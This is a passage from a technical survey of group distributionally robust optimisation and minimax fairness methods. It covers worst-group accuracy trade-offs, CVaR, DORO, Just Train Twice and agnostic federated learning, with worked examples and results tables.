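Whether group DRO makes fewer errors in use depends on how common the rare group is there. As an illustration, suppose that the worst-group accuracies of 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO both belong to waterbirds on land, and treat the other three groups as one block. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training data, so the average accuracies imply an accuracy on the block of 97.4% for ERM and 93.5% for group DRO. If s is the share of waterbirds on land in use, group DRO has the higher average accuracy when

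$$27.7 \, s \; > \; 3.9 \, (1 - s)$$

Group DRO is more accurate overall than ERM once the worst group makes up more than about 12% of the photographs, ten times its share of the training data. If the group made up a quarter of the photographs, group DRO would classify 93.0% of all the photographs correctly and ERM 89.0%.

Equal weights would have higher average accuracy than ERM above a share of about 8%, and group DRO would overtake equal weights only above about 33%. Equal weights therefore have the highest average accuracy of the three under a moderate shift.

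The calculation ignores several things:

- The worst group under group DRO may not be waterbirds on land. Its accuracy on them would then be above 91.4%, and the break-even share would be slightly lower.
- The mix of the other three groups may change too. If landbirds on water also became more common, a model that relies on the background would make more mistakes on them.
- The accuracies are estimates. Changing the two differences by one standard error each, in opposite directions, moves the break-even share to between about 10% and 14%.
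- Some errors cost more than others. If a mistake on a waterbird on land were ten times as costly as any other mistake, group DRO would be the better choice above a share of about 1.4%.

### Harm that does not help the worst group

Group DRO can leave other groups worse off without helping the worst group. Suppose model A has losses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 on three groups, and model B has losses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Group DRO's objective is 0.5 for both models, although B is better for the third group and no worse for the other two. Training can produce a model like A because a group whose weight has fallen to almost zero has almost no influence on the model.

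Under minimax Pareto fairness, Martinez and colleagues choose the model on the Pareto frontier with the lowest worst-group loss. This rules out A. Their algorithm trains a model with one set of weights, finds the groups whose loss is at or above the lowest worst-group loss so far, moves some weight to those groups and trains again. Every group keeps a positive weight, so a model that fully minimises the weighted loss is on the frontier. This is because any model that was better for one group and no worse for the others would have a lower weighted loss.

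If the losses and model class are convex, each model on the frontier can be obtained with some choice of weights. Martinez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet this condition when it is applied to their predictions, because a large enough network can reproduce the average of two other networks' predictions. Even if a model on the frontier exists, training may not find it.

The criterion can still leave ties. A third model with losses of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.3 would also be on the frontier, and it has the same worst-group loss as B. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, break such ties by overall error. Their relaxed version of minimax fairness sets a cap γ on every group's loss and minimises the average loss under that cap:

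$$\min_\theta \; \sum_g p_g L_g(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_g(\theta) \le \gamma \;\text{ for every group } g$$

One way to balance the two goals is to minimize average loss while keeping every group's loss at or below a cap γ. Setting γ to the lowest achievable worst-group loss selects the minimax model with the best average. Raising γ gives up some protection for the worst group in exchange for a better average, and once γ reaches the worst group's loss under ERM, the result is ERM.

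The algorithm gives each group a weight of p_g + λ_g, where the extra weight λ_g starts at zero. After each round of training, it updates λ_g:

$$\lambda_g \leftarrow \max\big(0, \; \lambda_g + \eta \, (L_g - \gamma)\big)$$

A group gains weight while its loss is above the cap and loses any extra weight once its loss is below it. No group's weight falls below its share of the data, so training continues to reduce the losses of groups that already meet the cap.

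This control over the cap takes more computation in theory. For four groups and an error of 0.1, the guarantee requires about 70 rounds for the pure minimax problem and about 292,000 for the capped one, and each round is a full training run. Both figures are upper bounds. The final model is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds.

Diana and colleagues varied the cap on COMPAS, a dataset of arrests in Florida, where the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. They capped the false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model marked as likely to reoffend. The model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in one group. A cap of 5% gave an overall error of 39%. Lowering the cap to zero, which a model can meet by predicting that nobody will reoffend, raised the overall error to 44%. These figures are for the training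 data, so they show the available trade-offs and not performance on new cases.

### Levelling down

Many fairness methods try to make performance equal across groups. A developer can meet that goal by making predictions worse for the better-served group, which philosophers call levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can first mark more of the uncertain cases among Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. When further false alarms become unacceptable, the developer can close the remaining gap by marking some white patients as low risk. This makes the rates of missed cancers equal, but the system then misses more cancers among white patients and catches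 no more among Black patients.

This happens because an equality rule doesn't specify how high the groups' detection rates must be, so both can be 90% or both can be 50%. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the rule, and the way to close a gap that loses the least accuracy is to change the least certain predictions in both groups, in opposite directions.

Zietlow and colleagues found a more extreme version in image networks. On CelebA, most of the fairness methods they tested reduced the accuracy gap between men and women by lowering accuracy for both. As with unregularised group DRO, the networks already fitted their training images almost perfectly, so the training data showed hardly any gap to correct. Their groups did not include the label, so this result does not contradict the large gains from balancing groups that do, such as blond men.

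A minimax rule never requires levelling down. If a model has the same loss c on every group, the minimax model's worst loss is at most c, so every group does at least as well under the minimax model. On COMPAS, Diana and colleagues found that the minimax model's group errors ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5%, while a method that equalised the errors gave every group an error of 38% to 39%. In a regression on bicycle rentals grouped by season, the only effect of equalising the errors was to raise those for autumn and winter.

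The levelling-down objection still has some force against plain group DRO, which does not penalise needless harm to groups below the maximum. Restricting the choice to the Pareto frontier removes that problem, but minimax still allows any loss to the other groups for even the smallest gain to the worst one, as long as no other group becomes the new worst. In the earlier example with a constant and a noisy distribution, it traded a loss of 0.21 on one for a gain of 0.03 on the other. One group benefits, so this is not levelling down, but many people would reject the exchange.

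Mittelstadt and colleagues consider when levelling down might be justified. It can be necessary to remove an unfair advantage when people compete for something scarce, such as university places. Levelling down can also be a protest, as when Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. They argue that these reasons seldom apply to machine learning. Cancer screening is a clear example, because a correct result for one patient does not prevent a correct result for another, although follow-up scans may be scarce.

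They propose minimum rate constraints instead, which require every group to reach a set rate, such as the share of cancers detected. As with the cap of Diana and colleagues, harming a group that already meets the constraint does not help satisfy it. They set a separate decision threshold for each group, so the system needs each person's group as an input when it is in use. On census data, raising the required rate of positive decisions first raised only the disadvantaged group's rate, until the two groups were equal, and then raised both. For the same degree of equality, this approach usually reduces accuracy more than levelling down does.

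### Average, minimax or something between

Minimising average loss gives the fewest errors if the groups appear in the same proportions in use as in training and all errors are equally serious. But in the medical data that Konti and colleagues study, the proportions reflect which tests doctors happened to order, which may change with clinical practice.

Minimax does not depend on the group proportions, so it is a good choice when they are unknown or likely to change. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, also make an ethical argument for it, based on the philosopher John Rawls's view that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off. They add that high worst-group accuracy limits inequality, since the accuracy of any two groups can differ by at most the worst group's error rate. On Waterbirds, group DRO reduced this largest possible difference from 36.3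 points to 8.6.

However, the group with the lowest accuracy may not be the most disadvantaged. In the census data, Martinez and colleagues' logistic regression was right for 92.3% of women and 80.5% of men, so minimax training would favour men. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier on the same dataset predicted a high income much less often for women than for men. If lenders used such predictions to decide who received a loan, minimax training on accuracy would protect men, who would already receive more loans.

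Mittelstadt and colleagues also discuss sufficientarianism, a view of fairness that leads to an intermediate aim. Sufficientarians want everyone to reach an adequate minimum, which corresponds to a cap on each group's loss. A cap suits cases where people can agree on what performance is acceptable. Zietlow and colleagues apply the same test to deployment and recommend that developers release a model only if its error on the worst group is low enough.

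Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for the worse-off but count benefits to everyone. A penalty that keeps the group weights near equality, like the one that Shen and colleagues tune, has a similar effect. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) uses one based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights, a measure of how far two distributions differ. For fixed losses, the weights then settle at

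$$q_g \; \propto \; e^{L_g / \tau}$$

where τ is the strength of the penalty. With losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the weights are 0.46 and 0.54 if τ is 5, 0.31 and 0.69 if τ is 1, and 0.02 and 0.98 if τ is 0.2. Because no weight reaches zero, a model that fully minimises this objective is on the Pareto frontier. A very strong penalty leads to equal weights and not to ERM, so it still costs some average accuracy when group sizes are unequal.

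In *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rank the groups by accuracy after each pass through the data and give extra weight to several of the worst, based on their rank. If the method upweights the six worst groups, examples from the worst group count three times as much as usual, those from the second-worst 1.9 times and those from the third-worst 1.5 times.

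Looking beyond the single worst group makes most sense when there are many small groups. In one dataset used by Liu and colleagues, each group is 75 reviews by one Amazon customer, and the test set has 1,334 customers who do not appear in training. ERM was right on 71.9% of these reviews on average but on only 12.0% for the worst customer. With so many small groups, the lowest score is partly due to chance, and a method that concentrates on one customer may learn little that helps the others. They report that their method generalised better than group DRO to new customers.

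## When group labels are missing or wrong

Every method so far, apart from ordinary training, needs group labels for at least some of the data. These labels are often missing. Labelling is expensive because annotators must, in the case of CivilComments, mark every identity a comment mentions. US law bars lenders from asking loan applicants about their race except to show compliance with anti-discrimination rules (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020, *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*), and people may also prefer not to say. Sometimes the groups themselves are unknown. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, give the example of lung cancer scans, where a single label can cover solid and subsolid tumours in central and peripheral positions, some of them rare.

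Without group labels, we cannot measure a group's loss, but we can still limit the loss of every group above a certain size, whoever belongs to it.

### A bound that needs only a minimum size

Suppose that every group of interest makes up at least a fraction α of the n training examples. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the αn largest losses. Write ℓ₍ᵢ₎ for the i-th largest loss, and take αn to be a whole number. For a group with n_g ≥ αn examples,

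$$L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g} \ell_{(i)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha n} \ell_{(i)} \;=\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)$$

The first inequality holds because no n_g examples can have a higher average loss than the n_g examples with the largest losses. The second holds because including the next-largest losses cannot raise the average. A model with a low CVaR therefore has a low training loss on every group of that size, including groups that nobody thought of.

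The bound can be loose. Suppose that, out of 100 examples, a group of ten has a mean loss of 0.8, while the ten worst examples average 2.0. With α = 0.1, the group's loss is correctly bounded by 2.0, but training reduces the loss on the ten worst examples, and perhaps none of them is in the group. A training step could improve CVaR by lowering their average to 1.2 while raising the group's loss from 0.8 to 1.0. The bound is exact when the group consists of the ten worst examples.

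Someone still has to supply α, and Li and colleagues describe a survey that estimates it without revealing anyone's group. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and give the answer assigned to the second result. If a share β of people report belonging to the protected group, the group's estimated share is α = 2β − 1/2, so a β of 30% gives an estimate of 10%. With 1,000 people, the standard error of that estimate is about three percentage points, which is large relative to a 10% share.

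CVaR sometimes does as well as group DRO. In the coin-toss example of Mohri and colleagues, three-quarters of the pooled examples are class 1. If α is 1/2 and the model gives class 1 a probability r above 1/2, the worst half of the data consists of all the class 0 examples and equally many from class 1, the same mix as in the coin-toss group. If r is below 1/2, the worst half is all class 1, like the other group. CVaR equals the larger group loss at every r, so, like group DRO, it selects r = 1/2. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) gives more general examples, in which the CVaR solution moves from the average solution towards the minimax one as the method guards against smaller subpopulations.

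In noisier data, CVaR can mistake bad luck for a group. Duchi and colleagues therefore average the loss over the possible labels for each input first, and then take the worst fraction of the inputs:

$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]-\eta\big)_+\big]\Big\}$$

Here (a)₊ is a if a is positive and zero otherwise, and the best threshold η separates the worst fraction from the rest. An unlucky outcome no longer counts against an input whose expected loss is low. But most inputs occur only once, with one label, so the method has to assume that similar inputs have similar expected losses. Its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features grows. With ten features, halving the error term in one version would take about 2,000 times as much data, although Duchi and colleagues saw better results in their experiments.

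The basic version also assumes that each input has the same label probabilities in every group. The coin-toss groups violate this. They share a single input, so averaging over its labels gives the ordinary average loss, and the method selects ERM's r = 0.75. Duchi and colleagues extend the method to handle unmeasured factors that change the label probabilities, but the extension's bound is looser when those factors matter more.

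### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a chi-squared ball around the pooled data instead of CVaR. The worst-case loss over a ball of radius ρ is

$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\sqrt{1+\rho}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]}+\eta\Big\}$$

Examples with a loss below η get no weight, and the others are weighted in proportion to how far their loss exceeds η. If η is 0.5, an example with a loss of 2.5 gets ten times the weight of one with a loss of 0.7. CVaR would weight them equally if both were in the fraction with the highest losses.

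A group that makes up a share α of the data has a chi-squared divergence of at most 1/α − 1 from the pooled data. Hashimoto and colleagues set the radius to (1/α − 1)², which is 81 instead of 9 when α is 0.1. Their bound is valid for any group of at most half the data, but it is looser than necessary. Even with the smaller radius, the bound would never be tighter than CVaR, because the ball includes the distribution made up of the worst αn examples.

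Their main concern is what happens when a developer retrains a model on its own users. They model the expected number of users from group g in the next round as

$$\lambda_g^{(t+1)} = \lambda_g^{(t)}\,\nu(L_g) + b_g$$

where ν(L_g) is the share of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises, and b_g is the number of new arrivals. Suppose one group's true value is −1 and the other's is 1, the model predicts a single number under squared loss, and a share e^(−loss) of users stay. With equal groups, ERM predicts 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. If one group becomes slightly larger, the prediction moves towards it, so more of its users stay and more of the others leave. From these formulas, a small imbalance grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, each round, until the model serves almost only one group.

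Hashimoto and colleagues simulated this with two groups of equal size and a linear classifier that at first served both well. Under ERM, one group's accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds in most runs. DRO kept it at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems on people. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, varying the share of tweets in African-American English from 10% to 90%. Each of 1,000 online workers then retyped ten tweets with one of the systems, rated it from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. In a simulation they built from these answers, DRO raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for Standard American English.

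The experiment had no real users who left or stayed over successive rounds, and it assigned workers to a dialect at random, whether or not they spoke it. Workers' comments suggest that they valued correct slang more than correct common words, a preference that the training loss did not measure. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the examples it treats as a minority may not match the groups that suffer discrimination.

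### Why accuracy may not change

For classifiers, this kind of training can favour the same model as ERM, as the theorem of Hu and colleagues implies. Count each mistake as a loss of 1 and each correct answer as 0. If a classifier has an overall error rate of e, the error rate in the worst fraction α of the examples is

$$\min\Big(1, \frac{e}{\alpha}\Big)$$

This bound depends only on the overall error rate e. With α = 0.1, it is 0.4 for a classifier with 4% errors and 0.6 for one with 6%, even if the first makes all its mistakes on one group and the second spreads them evenly across groups. The bound may be uninformative for a rare group. On Waterbirds, ERM's error rate was 2.7%, more than twice the 1.2% share of waterbirds on land, so the worst 1.2% of examples could all be mistakes.

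Hu and colleagues show that the problem remains when training uses cross-entropy instead of the error count. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, the worst-case solution still makes the predictions that are most accurate on the training distribution. A less flexible model can behave differently. Hu and colleagues trained linear models on eight datasets and measured the error after an unfavourable change in class proportions. The ball version had a higher error than ERM on five datasets and a lower error on two. On a dataset of letters, the error was 36.6% for ERM, 34.7% for the ball version and 22.5% for the version that reweighted whole classes.

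The theorem concerns classification accuracy, so it does not contradict the autocomplete result. In autocomplete, a change in the predicted probabilities can change the suggestions people see.

### Outliers and wrong labels

A mislabelled example has a high loss if the model confidently predicts its true label. Examples planted by an attacker or supplied by a dishonest client in federated learning can also have high losses. A method that uses only losses cannot distinguish these examples from members of a neglected group.

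In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem on COMPAS, with 5,049 people in the training data. CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Zhai and colleagues then removed the 1,000 examples that ERM fitted worst, in five rounds of 200, and both forms of DRO became stable and accurate. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM hardly changed, but DRO got much worse. The removed examples may have included people whom the model served badly, so the label-flipping result is clearer evidence of the problem.

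Their remedy, DORO, sorts the losses in each batch, discards the largest fraction ε and applies DRO to the rest. In the earlier example of 100 examples, the ten worst losses average 2.0. If two of those ten examples are mislabelled and have a loss of 6 each, the other eight average 1.0. Discarding the two mislabelled examples lowers the average of the ten worst to at most 1.0, much closer to the group's loss of 0.8.

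The table gives worst-group accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals for the mean over repeated runs. The groups overlap, and CelebA and CivilComments each have 16.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% ± 0.2 | 53.9% ± 2.0 | 64.6% ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.2% ± 0.3 | 66.4% ± 2.3 | 63.9% ± 4.4 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% ± 0.1 | 72.2% ± 3.1 | 68.0% ± 2.1 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.3% ± 0.6 | 67.8% ± 3.2 | 65.6% ± 1.5 |
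| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.2% ± 0.1 | 68.3% ± 1.8 | 67.2% ± 2.5 |

DORO had a higher average than plain DRO in all six comparisons, but the gains are clear only for CVaR on CelebA and for both methods on COMPAS. On COMPAS, the improvement over ERM is less than half a point. DORO also has an extra setting to tune, which Zhai and colleagues chose by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. They tried several ways of choosing a model without those labels and found none satisfactory.

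Discarding high-loss examples can also discard members of the group the method is supposed to protect. The smallest CelebA group in this test makes up about 0.8% of the images, so a filter that removes 1% could remove all of it. The best value of ε was about 0.5%, which Zhai and colleagues take as a guess at the dataset's real noise level. The theoretical bound on the worst group's loss offers little reassurance, because it is the larger of two terms, and the second is about 3 if α is 0.1, ε is 0.01 and the root-mean-square loss is at most 1.

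*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li et al., 2025) criticises DORO's algorithm for having no proof of convergence, and shows that its filter can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. Li and colleagues' own method uses gradients as well as losses. It gives weight to an example only if fitting that example would also reduce the largest losses, so an example with a high loss and a zero gradient gets no weight. The method uses the same gradients to look for outliers.

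### Guessing groups from a first model's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) relies on the tendency of a briefly trained ERM model to learn the spurious correlation first. It trains such a model, collects the training examples that the model misclassifies, and then trains a second model in which each of these examples counts several times. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified about 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of its mistakes, compared with 1.2% of the training data.

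The table gives the methods' worst-group accuracies. The methods were tuned on validation data with group labels, and some of the group DRO results come from earlier work.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

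Just Train Twice closed about three-quarters of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Keeping the weights steady seems to matter as much as finding the right examples. CVaR, like Just Train Twice, gives weight to badly fitted examples, but it reselects them at every step. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land among the examples it selected varied between 1% and 10%. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues updated the list of mistakes in Just Train Twice every 10 or 20 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50 passes.

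Replacing each mistake on the list with a random example from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the specific examples hardly mattered. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered worst-group accuracy by six points, although their background fits the usual pattern. Waterbirds are the rarer class, so part of the benefit comes from balancing the classes.

That may explain why Just Train Twice was barely better than ERM on average in the wider comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, and worse than reweighting the classes, which needs no first model.

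The method trains without group labels but still uses them to choose its settings. When the settings were chosen by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.5%. A small set with group labels can be enough, since 119 validation images gave 86.9%, but about 60 gave only 76.0%.

*ProME* (2026) also builds its groups without group labels in training, but treats model selection as part of the same problem. It compares candidate models after repairing their final classifiers, so the comparison reflects the model the developer will use.

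### Partial and uncertain labels

Group labels on some examples can narrow down the possible groups of the rest. Lokhande and colleagues consider every assignment of the unlabelled examples that agrees with the known labels and roughly matches the group proportions, and train against the one with the highest worst-group loss. If the true assignment is among those considered, their objective is an upper bound on the group DRO objective under the true labels.

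With no labels and exact proportions, the worst assignment gives the highest losses to the smallest group, so the objective is CVaR. Knowing some of the labels can tighten this bound. In the example with 100 people, suppose that the ten worst each have a loss of 2.0 and nobody else exceeds 1.0. Suppose also that five of the group's ten members are known and have an average loss of 0.8, and that seven of the ten worst people are known to be outside the group. At worst, the other five members are the remaining three people with a loss of 2.0 and two with a loss of 1.0, so the bound falls from 2.0 to 1.2.

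The group proportions usually have to be estimated from the labelled examples, which is safe only if labels are missing completely at random. If members of a minority withhold their answers more often, the estimate will understate their group's size. Lokhande and colleagues allow for some error in the proportions, but allowing for more error loosens the bound. They chose this approach partly because predicting someone's group can reveal what that person wanted to conceal, or label them falsely.

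Other methods do predict the missing labels. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes, trains a first model to predict groups from a few labelled examples and then runs group DRO on the predictions. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, keep the predictions as probabilities. With π_ig for the probability that example i belongs to group g, the group's loss becomes

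$$L_g(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i \pi_{ig}\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i \pi_{ig}}$$

A photograph with both land and water behind the bird can then count as 0.6 of an example in one group and 0.4 in another. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the methods use all, a tenth or a twentieth of the validation group labels.

| Share of validation labels | Waterbirds: Just Train Twice / SSA / Ghosal and Li | CelebA: Just Train Twice / SSA / Ghosal and Li |
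|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.7% / 89.0% / 91.0% | 81.1% / 89.8% / 90.0% |
| 10% | 86.9% / 88.9% / 90.3% | 81.1% / 90.0% / 90.6% |
| 5% | 76.0% / 87.1% / 89.2% | 82.2% / 86.7% / 89.4% |

Group DRO with labels for all the training and validation data reached 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA. Ghosal and Li's results differ from these by about as much as results vary between runs, which is too little to show that probabilities work better than true labels. The comparison does show that a few dozen labels can replace several thousand when the missing attribute is as easy to see as a background. On CelebA, their method has to predict each person's gender, the kind of guess that Lokhande and colleagues avoid.

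In 2026, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reported similar savings. Its method uses a small reference set to weight the training data, and reached 89.8% accuracy on Waterbirds with about 60 reference images. With no group labels in training or model selection, it used the whole validation set as the reference and reached 89.3%, 1.6 points below the standard version. But the Waterbirds validation set is better balanced than the training set, which provides information about the groups even without their labels, so the same result can't be expected when the validation data is as imbalanced as the training data. Accuracy also fell from 90.9% to 82.5% when 30% of the class labels in the reference set were wrong.

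A developer who cannot retrain the model has fewer options. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) corrects a trained network at inference time, without bias labels or any change to its parameters. This raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Both results are well below those of methods that retrain.

### Labels that describe the wrong groups

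Even a low error rate in group labels can leave a rare group with more mislabelled examples than correct ones. The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land. If 10% of the background labels were wrong, the group labelled "waterbird on land" would contain about 106 waterbirds on water and only about 50 on land. About two-thirds of the extra weight for that group would then go to images that fit the spurious correlation.

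Automatic tools can make such errors. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* used one that computes a heatmap of the pixels behind each prediction and then clusters the heatmaps. It worked poorly when the features were complex or the minority groups were very small, which is when group labels would be most useful.

Accurate labels can be useless too, if they describe the wrong attribute. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones et al., 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that performed better for one sex. Balancing the data by sex did not close the gap. Later work found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as shortcuts. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, performance was equal for both sexes.

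Alloula and colleagues built four datasets with the same structure, two of which use photographs or X-rays of people. In the training data, an attribute such as a pacemaker agrees with the label in 95% of examples from one half of the population and 80% from the other, or 87.5% overall. In the test data, the attribute is unrelated to the label. If the groups are the two halves, putting all the weight on the second half lowers the agreement only to 80%, so a model can still use the attribute as a shortcut to predict the label. If the groups are defined by both attribute and label, reweighting can lower the agreement to 50%, which removes the shortcut.

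In one study, researchers trained 306 models with group DRO, resampling and two other methods, using groups that were coarse, fine, random or partly mislabelled. Some groupings gave large improvements over ERM, and others did worse. They attribute this to how well reweighting the groups can reproduce the unbiased test distribution. A gap in accuracy between men and women is therefore a reason to look for its cause, because the best way to close it may be to use groups other than men and women.

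## Federated learning, where each data holder is a group

In federated learning, clients such as phones or hospitals train a shared model but keep their own data. Each client can count as a group, so the groups need no extra labeling. In federated averaging (FedAvg), the standard method, a central server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each trains it for a few steps on its own data and returns the new parameters. The server averages the returned models, weighting each client by its number of examples, and starts the next round.

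With these weights, FedAvg has the same objective as ERM on the pooled data, so a client with 10,000 examples counts 100 times as much as one with 100. In an example from Mohri and colleagues, most of the training data comes from an expensive phone, and technical users make up 70% of its owners but only 5% of the owners of other phones. The trained model then suits technical users, even if most of its eventual users are not technical.

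### Agnostic federated learning, step by step

Mohri and colleagues call their version of group DRO agnostic federated learning, because it makes no assumption about the mixture of clients in use. The server keeps the model and one weight per client. In a federated system, each step of the version they tested would run as follows:

1. The server sends the model to every client.
2. Each client draws one of its examples and returns the gradient of the loss on it. The server moves the model against the weighted sum of these gradients.
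3. One client, which the server picks at random, also reports its loss on a random example. The server multiplies this loss by the number of clients and by a step size, and adds the result to that client's weight.
4. The server replaces the weights with the closest set of non-negative numbers that sum to one.

At the end, the server returns the average of the models from all steps. For convex losses, the error bound again shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps.

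This algorithm adds to the weights, so a weight can reach zero, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm multiplies them. With two clients whose losses are fixed at 0.2 and 1.0, equal starting weights, a step size of 0.5 and updates that use exact losses, the first client's weight falls to 0.3, then 0.1, then 0. Under the multiplicative update, it would be 0.23 after three steps. A client with zero weight has no influence on the model, but its weight starts to rise again as soon as its loss exceeds the other client's, without the delay of the multiplicative update.

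The experiments compared this method with training on the pooled data. In the table, "worst" is the result for the worst-performing group. Both methods performed worst on the same group in each experiment: people with doctorates in one, shirts in another, and documents in the third.

| Task | Groups | Pooled training: worst / overall | Agnostic training: worst / overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person earn over $50,000? (accuracy) | With or without a doctorate | 69.6% / 82.1% | 71.5% / 80.1% |
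| Which garment is in the picture? (accuracy) | Shirts, pullovers, T-shirts | 71.2% / 81.8% | 74.5% / 82.3% |
| Predict the next word (perplexity, lower is better) | Documents, film dialogue | 97.0 / 68.2 | 86.3 / 80.0 |

Only 413 of the 32,561 people in the income data have a doctorate. A model trained on them alone reached 73.6% accuracy on that group but only 53.1% on everyone else, so agnostic training was a reasonable compromise. In the clothing test both figures improved, but each group there is a single class, so the method amounts to class weighting. The trade-off was largest in the text test, where perplexity fell by 10.7 on documents but rose by 16.0 on film dialogue.

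The results in the first two rows are averages over 50 runs, and the gains for the worst group are unlikely to be due to chance. But none of the tests had more than three groups, and none limited communication.

### Why local training causes drift

Phones cannot exchange messages with a server at every gradient step. Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* that a direct implementation of the method would need a few hundred thousand rounds of communication. FedAvg needs fewer rounds because clients take several local steps in each one. But these local steps cause client drift, in which each client's model moves towards the best model for its own data and the average of these models may not suit any client.

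Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and two clients have the losses

$$L_1 = a^2 + 9b^2, \qquad L_2 = 9(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2$$

The minimax solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, where both losses are 0.90. If each client trains until its own loss is zero, client 1 returns (0, 0) and client 2 returns (1, 1). Every weighted average of these two models has a equal to b, and the best of them has a worst-client loss of 2.5. No choice of client weights can repair this. With a local step size of 0.05 and equal weights, training settles at the following values:

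| Local steps per round | a | b | Loss of each client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 2.25 |

Smaller steps reduce the drift but slow the training.

Clients also differ in speed. If a fast phone takes five local steps while a slow one takes two, the fast phone's update is larger and has more effect on the average. Sharma, Panda and Joshi (2023) show in *Federated Minimax Optimization with Client Heterogeneity* that training then minimises a different objective, in which each client's weight is multiplied by its number of steps. Suppose the server gives a weight of 0.7 to a high-loss client on the slow phone and 0.3 to a client on the fast one. After normalisation, their effective weights are 0.48 and 0.52, so the slow client no longer has more influence than the fast one.

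Sharma and colleagues divide each client's update by its number of local steps before averaging. This restores the intended weights but does not remove the drift caused by differences in the data. For nonconvex losses, they prove that the number of rounds grows with 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε⁷ in earlier analyses. As before, ε measures only how far the result is from a stationary point.

*FedeRage* (2026) also describes drift as an unintended reweighting of the clients. It minimises the worst-case loss over a neighbourhood of the distorted mixture, rather than trying to restore the weights exactly. The size of the neighbourhood sets how far training moves from ordinary averaging towards the full worst case.

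### Working with a few clients at a time

Only some clients are available in any round, but the weight update depends on losses from all of them, including at the intermediate models that local training produces. *Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging* (Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi, 2021) introduced DRFA, an algorithm that estimates these losses with a "snapshot". Before each round, the server picks one of the upcoming local steps at random. It then samples clients with probabilities equal to their weights, and they return their final models and their models at the chosen step.

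The server averages the final models to get the next shared model. It also averages the snapshots and sends the result to a second, uniformly sampled set of clients, which report their losses on it. If 10 of 100 clients report, the server multiplies each loss by 10 to make up for the missing ones. Because the step was random, the estimate is right on average for the whole round, and the weights need only one update per round. This requires a second model in each message and a second exchange with clients.

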